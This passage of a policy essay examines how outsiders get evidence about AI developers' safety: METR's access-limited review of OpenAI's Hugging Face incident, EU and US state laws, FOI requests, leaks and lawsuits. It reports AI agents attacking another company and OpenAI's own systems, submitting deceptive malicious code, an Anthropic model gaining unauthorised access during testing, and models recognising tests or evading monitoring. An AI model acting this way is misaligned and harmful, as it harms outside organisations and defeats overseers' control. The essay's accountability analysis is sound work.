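The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol agents analyse them. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on that same model. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data. Another described a malicious code submission without making clear that it was deceptive. METR saw no outright lies but was not confident it would have noticed any. The work used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI, so METR depended on the company for its tools as well as its evidence.

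OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why, one of which OpenAI had added. Several important matters stayed closed:

- METR could not query the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.
- The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.
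- It also excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's safeguards and the quality of its internal investigation.

Locking away a model after it attacked another company was a sensible precaution, but it meant that METR could study only what the model had already done. In a proposal covered by The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR argues that outside experts should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

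OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had made any important undisclosed cuts, which it had not. Other evaluators should ask for the same right, because without it readers can't tell whether a cut is harmless.

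METR also admits that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced its judgement during drafting and editing, although it stands by its conclusions.

OpenAI writes in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment informed its analysis. METR did not see the report before publication or check its claims, so METR's involvement does not confirm OpenAI's account. For a later review, which METR published in October, OpenAI gave one METR employee and one from Redwood three weeks to test its monitoring of internal agents.

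### Reviewing a developer's own safety report

An evaluator can also look for weaknesses in the developer's own case that its model is safe. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using an unredacted copy that Anthropic provided. Anthropic sent a revised version on 3 March, and METR expected the public report to change to match it. Brundage and colleagues count an earlier review of this kind among the first audits at the lowest level they define.

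In another report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. The report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a survey about the use of its models, which Anthropic only summarised for the public. METR (2026) reviewed the argument using additional non-public material. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers did not consider whether Anthropic was right to withhold the full evidence.

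Such a review can show whether the evidence supports the conclusion, something readers of a summary cannot judge. But the developer still chooses what to measure. The UK's benefits department never tested its model for benefit advances for bias by race, and a reviewer who only checked the department's calculations would have found nothing wrong.

### Who chooses, who pays and who publishes

The Dutch cities also let outsiders in, but on different terms.

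| | Journalists in Rotterdam and Amsterdam | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The journalists approached the cities | OpenAI decided whom to admit |
| Who paid? | The newsrooms | METR, with free computing credit from OpenAI |
| Who set the questions? | The journalists | Both sides, by agreement |
| Who controlled publication? | The journalists | METR, but OpenAI could remove non-public information |
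| What if the owner refused? | They could appeal under freedom-of-information law | They had no right to insist |

The last row explains much of the rest. The journalists in Rotterdam could appeal, so they did not need the city's goodwill to continue. An AI developer may not grant access again to an evaluator who publishes something it dislikes.

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free access. AVERI's $7.5 million in initial funding came partly from AI company employees, according to The Decoder. Donations from staff who want more scrutiny of their employers differ from funding by the employers themselves, but those staff may own shares in the companies.

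An evaluator that refuses developers' money still depends on them for access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on model evaluations since 2023, and METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish many of their models' parameters. Every listed evaluation of an American company's model involved the company, though METR may have preferred to cooperate because cooperation gets it more information.

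### Legal duties and voluntary promises

Platformer noted that OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail about the attack. Two legal scholars quoted by Common Dreams objected that everyone known to have examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a US federal body that can demand documents and testimony, as air accident investigators can, and bring in experts such as METR.

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or through independent experts that the Commission, not the developer, appoints. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code.

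The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign the chapter on safety promise to have qualified outsiders test their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one. They also promise some evaluators free access after release, including to the model's reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers would still choose their own testers, and while few organisations have the necessary skills, some could skip outside testing because they can't find a qualified evaluator.

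In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Audits under the law, SB 315, don't begin until 2028.

The federal commitments have an earlier deadline but are voluntary. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies must therefore choose their auditors before they know the minimum standards for their internal controls, which are not due until 31 January 2027.

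A company that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapse of the energy company Enron as a warning about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. They propose standard contracts that would stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors. They also want a public body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

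## Evidence on AI companies obtained without their consent

Freedom-of-information laws bind only public bodies, so nobody can use them to request documents from OpenAI or Google. But people can request documents that a company has given to a government. In Sweden, journalists got data from the inspectorate ISF after the benefits agency had refused to release it. Frontier developers now file safety reports with the state of California and must answer questions from the European Commission, so outsiders could try requesting those reports and answers from those bodies.

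### Asking the regulator

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which outsiders can't test. The public can't get either through the California Public Records Act. The bill's text, as published by CalMatters, exempts "a report of a critical safety incident", the risk assessments and reports by employees.

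New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar rule. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes reports of incidents and of internal risks as "exempt from disclosure under Article 6 of the New York Public Officers Law", the state's freedom-of-information law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says large developers must also file disclosure statements every two years. The exemption does not mention these statements, but they will probably describe the company more than its models. The regulator can also consider further publication requirements, so New York could make more information public without a new law.

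| Law | What the authority receives | Can the public get it on request? | What becomes public anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Incident reports, summaries of internal risk assessments | No | Safety frameworks; anonymised yearly figures from 2027 |
| RAISE Act | Incident reports, assessments of internal risk | No | Safety frameworks; anonymised yearly figures from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Technical and safety documents, answers to questions | Anyone in the EU can ask, but the Commission can refuse | A summary of the training data |

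Anonymised figures will be a poor substitute for the reports. If California announces ten incidents in a year, readers won't know whether one company had all ten.

A new incident report may describe a weakness that the company has not yet fixed, which is a good reason to keep it secret. Companies may also report more frankly if their competitors can't read the reports. The California legislature wanted reporting to help the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively", according to the findings reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), and secrecy does not prevent that. But neither exemption has an end date, even though these reasons weaken once the company has fixed the fault.

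Some of the evidence may come out later. California can share incident reports with its legislature, the governor and the federal government, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. Developers that redact their published safety documents must say why and keep the unredacted versions for five years, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, so a court could order a company to produce them. Denmark's benefits agency, by contrast, overwrites its lists of high-risk cases, so nobody can recover them.

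Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to "respect the confidentiality of information and data obtained in carrying out their tasks", including source code (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 78*). Margoni and King (2026) point out that this protection does not apply where trade secrets law allows disclosure in the public interest. EU law also gives residents a general right to request documents that the Commission holds.

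A journalist tested that right by asking the Commission for a risk report that the social network X had filed under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission refused, citing X's commercial interests, an investigation and an audit, according to Digital Watch's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access*. The Commission relied on a general presumption against disclosure and did not assess the report itself. The European Ombudswoman called this maladministration, but she cannot order the Commission to release anything.

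A safety report on an AI model would probably be harder to get than a social media platform's risk report, because the AI Act does not require developers to publish their full safety documents. The Ombudswoman argued that the Digital Services Act ultimately requires platforms to publish their risk reports, according to The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman blasts EU executive for withholding key social media risk report*.

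### Governments as customers and testers

Public bodies also buy AI systems, and their contracts are public records. The Electronic Privacy Information Center obtained contracts for a fraud-detection product as public records, but did not get the test results the contracts required. US federal law makes such results hard to get. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is exempt from disclosure at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer that lets a federal institute test an unreleased model will normally want that assurance.

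A request for the government's own findings is more likely to succeed, because the US exemption covers only information that came from outside the government. Officials could still argue that releasing the findings would reveal a company's secrets or threaten national security. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so freedom-of-information law covers it, but that law also protects information that companies supply in confidence.

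Governments don't need a developer's consent to test models whose parameters anyone can download. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The US government had an interest in finding fault with a Chinese rival, but other researchers can download the same model and check the result.

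Officials who use chatbots at work create another kind of public record. In 2025 New Scientist used a freedom-of-information request to get the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. The same year, the local broadcaster Cascade PBS obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations from officials in two cities in Washington state. These are real exchanges with a frontier model, and the developer had no say in their release.

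An auditor could go further and ask many public bodies for every chatbot conversation their staff had in randomly chosen weeks. Users would not choose which conversations to share, so this sample would be closer to Sweden's random checks than donated conversations are. But officials mostly ask for help with emails and policy documents, so the auditor would learn little about how a chatbot treats a lonely teenager. Agencies would also remove personal details before releasing the conversations, perhaps including details the auditor needs to compare groups.

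### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission can get evidence that the public cannot. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over the documents the Act obliges developers to keep and any other information needed to check compliance. Each request must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers (European Commission, *Article 91*). The maximum fine for breaking the rules is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

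Article 92 lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, evaluate the model itself if the documents don't show whether the developer complies. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) make this power much broader than any access developers have granted voluntarily. Access may cover the parameters, the source code and the computers that run the model, and may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of the tests, which prevents the company from seeing the questions and preparing answers to them, although the model may still detect that it is being tested.

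When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI developer in the previous 12 months. This rule addresses the main weakness of voluntary audits, which is that evaluators depend on the developer's goodwill. But it could count against the most experienced evaluators, such as METR, which signed a non-disclosure agreement to test GPT-5.6 Sol.

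The rules cover who may see the evidence during a case in far more detail than what the public will learn. A company facing a fine can have outside lawyers and technical experts read the Commission's file. The Commission can publish business secrets from the file only if it finds an overriding interest in disclosure, and the company then has one week to object. If a company ignores an order to identify its secrets, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.

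### How the Commission has used these powers

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, would not name the recipients, but she told Euractiv that the questions covered protection against theft, monitoring of models after release, and how much access developers give to external evaluators (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The question about access is valuable because evaluators who have signed confidentiality agreements may be unable to say publicly what a developer refused them.

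dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that by 9 October the Commission had also demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. The companies had voluntarily offered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

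In November the Commission asked for more information, including the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission does not seem to have used Article 92 against either company. In early December a spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The public knows roughly what the Commission asked but not what the companies answered.

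The companies may also have a legal defence. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If that defence holds, the Commission's powers might not cover the research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. METR was not allowed to query that model either.

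Even a full set of answers would need checking. An open letter described by Uuk criticizes the Act for resting its most demanding duties on developers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The Dutch tax administration's false denial to the data protection authority supports the case for verification. The AI Office is still working out how outside evaluators could spend long periods inside a developer. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (27 November 2026) invites experts to discuss what such evaluators should be free to publish and when a developer may redact their reports.

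### Leaks and whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what a company would not put in a report to a regulator. SB 53 protects staff who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible manager, but not if they give documents to a journalist. EU law does protect people who go public if the authorities have failed to act on their report or the public faces imminent danger. Since August 2026 that protection has covered breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has set up a channel for whistleblowers.

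Employers can still discourage staff from speaking. In 2024 the news site Vox published documents showing that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the story appeared.

In August 2025 Reuters reported on internal Meta guidelines, more than 200 pages long, on acceptable behaviour for its chatbots. The guidelines allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to the document, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the examples were wrong and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

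Outsiders could not have established by testing the chatbot that people with authority had approved flirtatious replies to children. An auditor who posed as a child and received such a reply would have shown that it was possible, but Meta could have called it a malfunction. The guidelines proved the approval, but they did not show how often chatbots flirted with children or how closely the models followed the guidelines. An auditor would need a sample of real conversations to find that out.

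### What lawsuits have made public

In US lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. New Mexico used it in a child-safety case against Meta. In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal messages from the case. In them, safety staff warned that companion chatbots could have sexual conversations, and colleagues described Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, as favouring fewer restrictions than staff had proposed. Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively. The messages were partly second-hand accounts of Zuckerberg's views, but unlike the leaked guidelines, they showed that the company knew of the risk.

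Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI also made internal material public, including emails between the founders and private notes by the company's president, Greg Brockman. These documents are good evidence of how the founders argued about money and control, but they provide much less evidence about how OpenAI's models behave.

The most useful evidence for an evaluator came from a copyright dispute. In November 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to give The New York Times and other publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had drawn them at random from about two years of consumer use and removed identifying details. Such a sample could reveal even very rare failures. If a certain kind of harmful reply appeared in one conversation in a million, about 20 of the conversations would contain one. If reviewers checked them all and found none,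 they could rule out rates above about

$$\frac{3}{20{,}000{,}000} = 0.15 \text{ per million conversations}$$

This calculation assumes that the conversations are independent and that reviewers recognise every failure.

But safety researchers cannot use the sample, because a protective order allows only the publishers' lawyers and experts to see the conversations, and only for the copyright case. OpenAI objected that almost all of the conversations were unrelated to the dispute and that having to produce them invaded its users' privacy. The privacy objection is serious, since people had confided in the chatbot without expecting a newspaper's lawyers to read their conversations. Even so, the case shows that a court can make a developer produce a random sample of real use.

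Users and their families already have records of the users' conversations with chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and quoted his exchanges with ChatGPT at length. OpenAI replied that the excerpts lacked context and filed fuller transcripts under seal, so the public could not check the family's selection against the rest. One person's conversations can show that a chatbot failed badly, but not how common such failures are.

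State governments are now bringing larger cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight other states followed on 14 October. The eight states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. *California sues OpenAI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that California sued on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face, which the state calls a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

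The states still have to prove the allegations in these complaints. Discovery in California's case could cover matters that OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded, such as the company's safeguards and how the agents' behaviour arose in training. OpenAI will probably ask the court to seal much of this material, with some justification where the documents would help attackers.

A settlement could also end a case before the evidence becomes public. In January 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' lawsuits over harm to children, without disclosing the terms. The families had no duty to go to trial so that researchers could see the evidence. A state attorney general has more reason to insist on publication, and could refuse to settle unless the documents are released.

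### Who should have to prove that a model is safe

When outsiders show a suspicious gap between groups, equality law requires the defendant to justify it. No general rule of this kind applies to AI companies' safety claims. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the state must prove a statement was false. The law does shift the burden of proof in retaliation disputes. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove it would have acted the same way anyway.

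For people harmed by a product, the nearest equivalent is the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a company fails to disclose court-ordered evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if one is likely but the technology is too complex for the claimant to prove it. In either case, the company can try to prove otherwise. Only people who have suffered certain kinds of harm can use these rules, so a researcher can't use them just because they doubt a developer's safety report.

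Supporters of a wider rule can point out that developers, like employers in discrimination cases, hold nearly all the evidence. Secrecy also helps developers at present, because a critic who can't see the monitoring records can't show that monitoring failed. If a company could lose the case by staying silent, it would have a reason to disclose. Drug companies already have to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it.

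The case against a strict rule is that nobody can prove a frontier model is safe in general, because people use it for almost anything, whereas a drug trial tests one product for a stated use. Even a narrow claim can be extremely expensive to prove. Ruling out failure rates above one in a million takes three million trials without a failure, or about 27 million if the model recognises 89 percent of them as tests and never fails in those. A strict rule could therefore amount to a ban, and legislators who want a ban should debate it openly.

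Shifting the burden could also make companies less honest. France's benefits agency disowned its own study once opponents used it in court. A developer that expected its own studies to be used against it might stop looking for problems or write its safety reports as legal defences. A law would therefore have to require the tests as well as their disclosure.

Equality law also has a clear trigger, which is a considerable difference between two groups. AI safety has no agreed number that should make a court suspicious, but a documented incident that contradicts a specific published claim could be the trigger instead. If a developer states that its monitoring catches dangerous behaviour by its agents, and its agents then attack another company, the developer would have to show a regulator that its claim was still justified. It would have to produce its monitoring records from before the attack,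 including those that its search for the incident had not picked out. This is much less than proving the model safe, and OpenAI could have done it after July 2026 without revealing the model's parameters.
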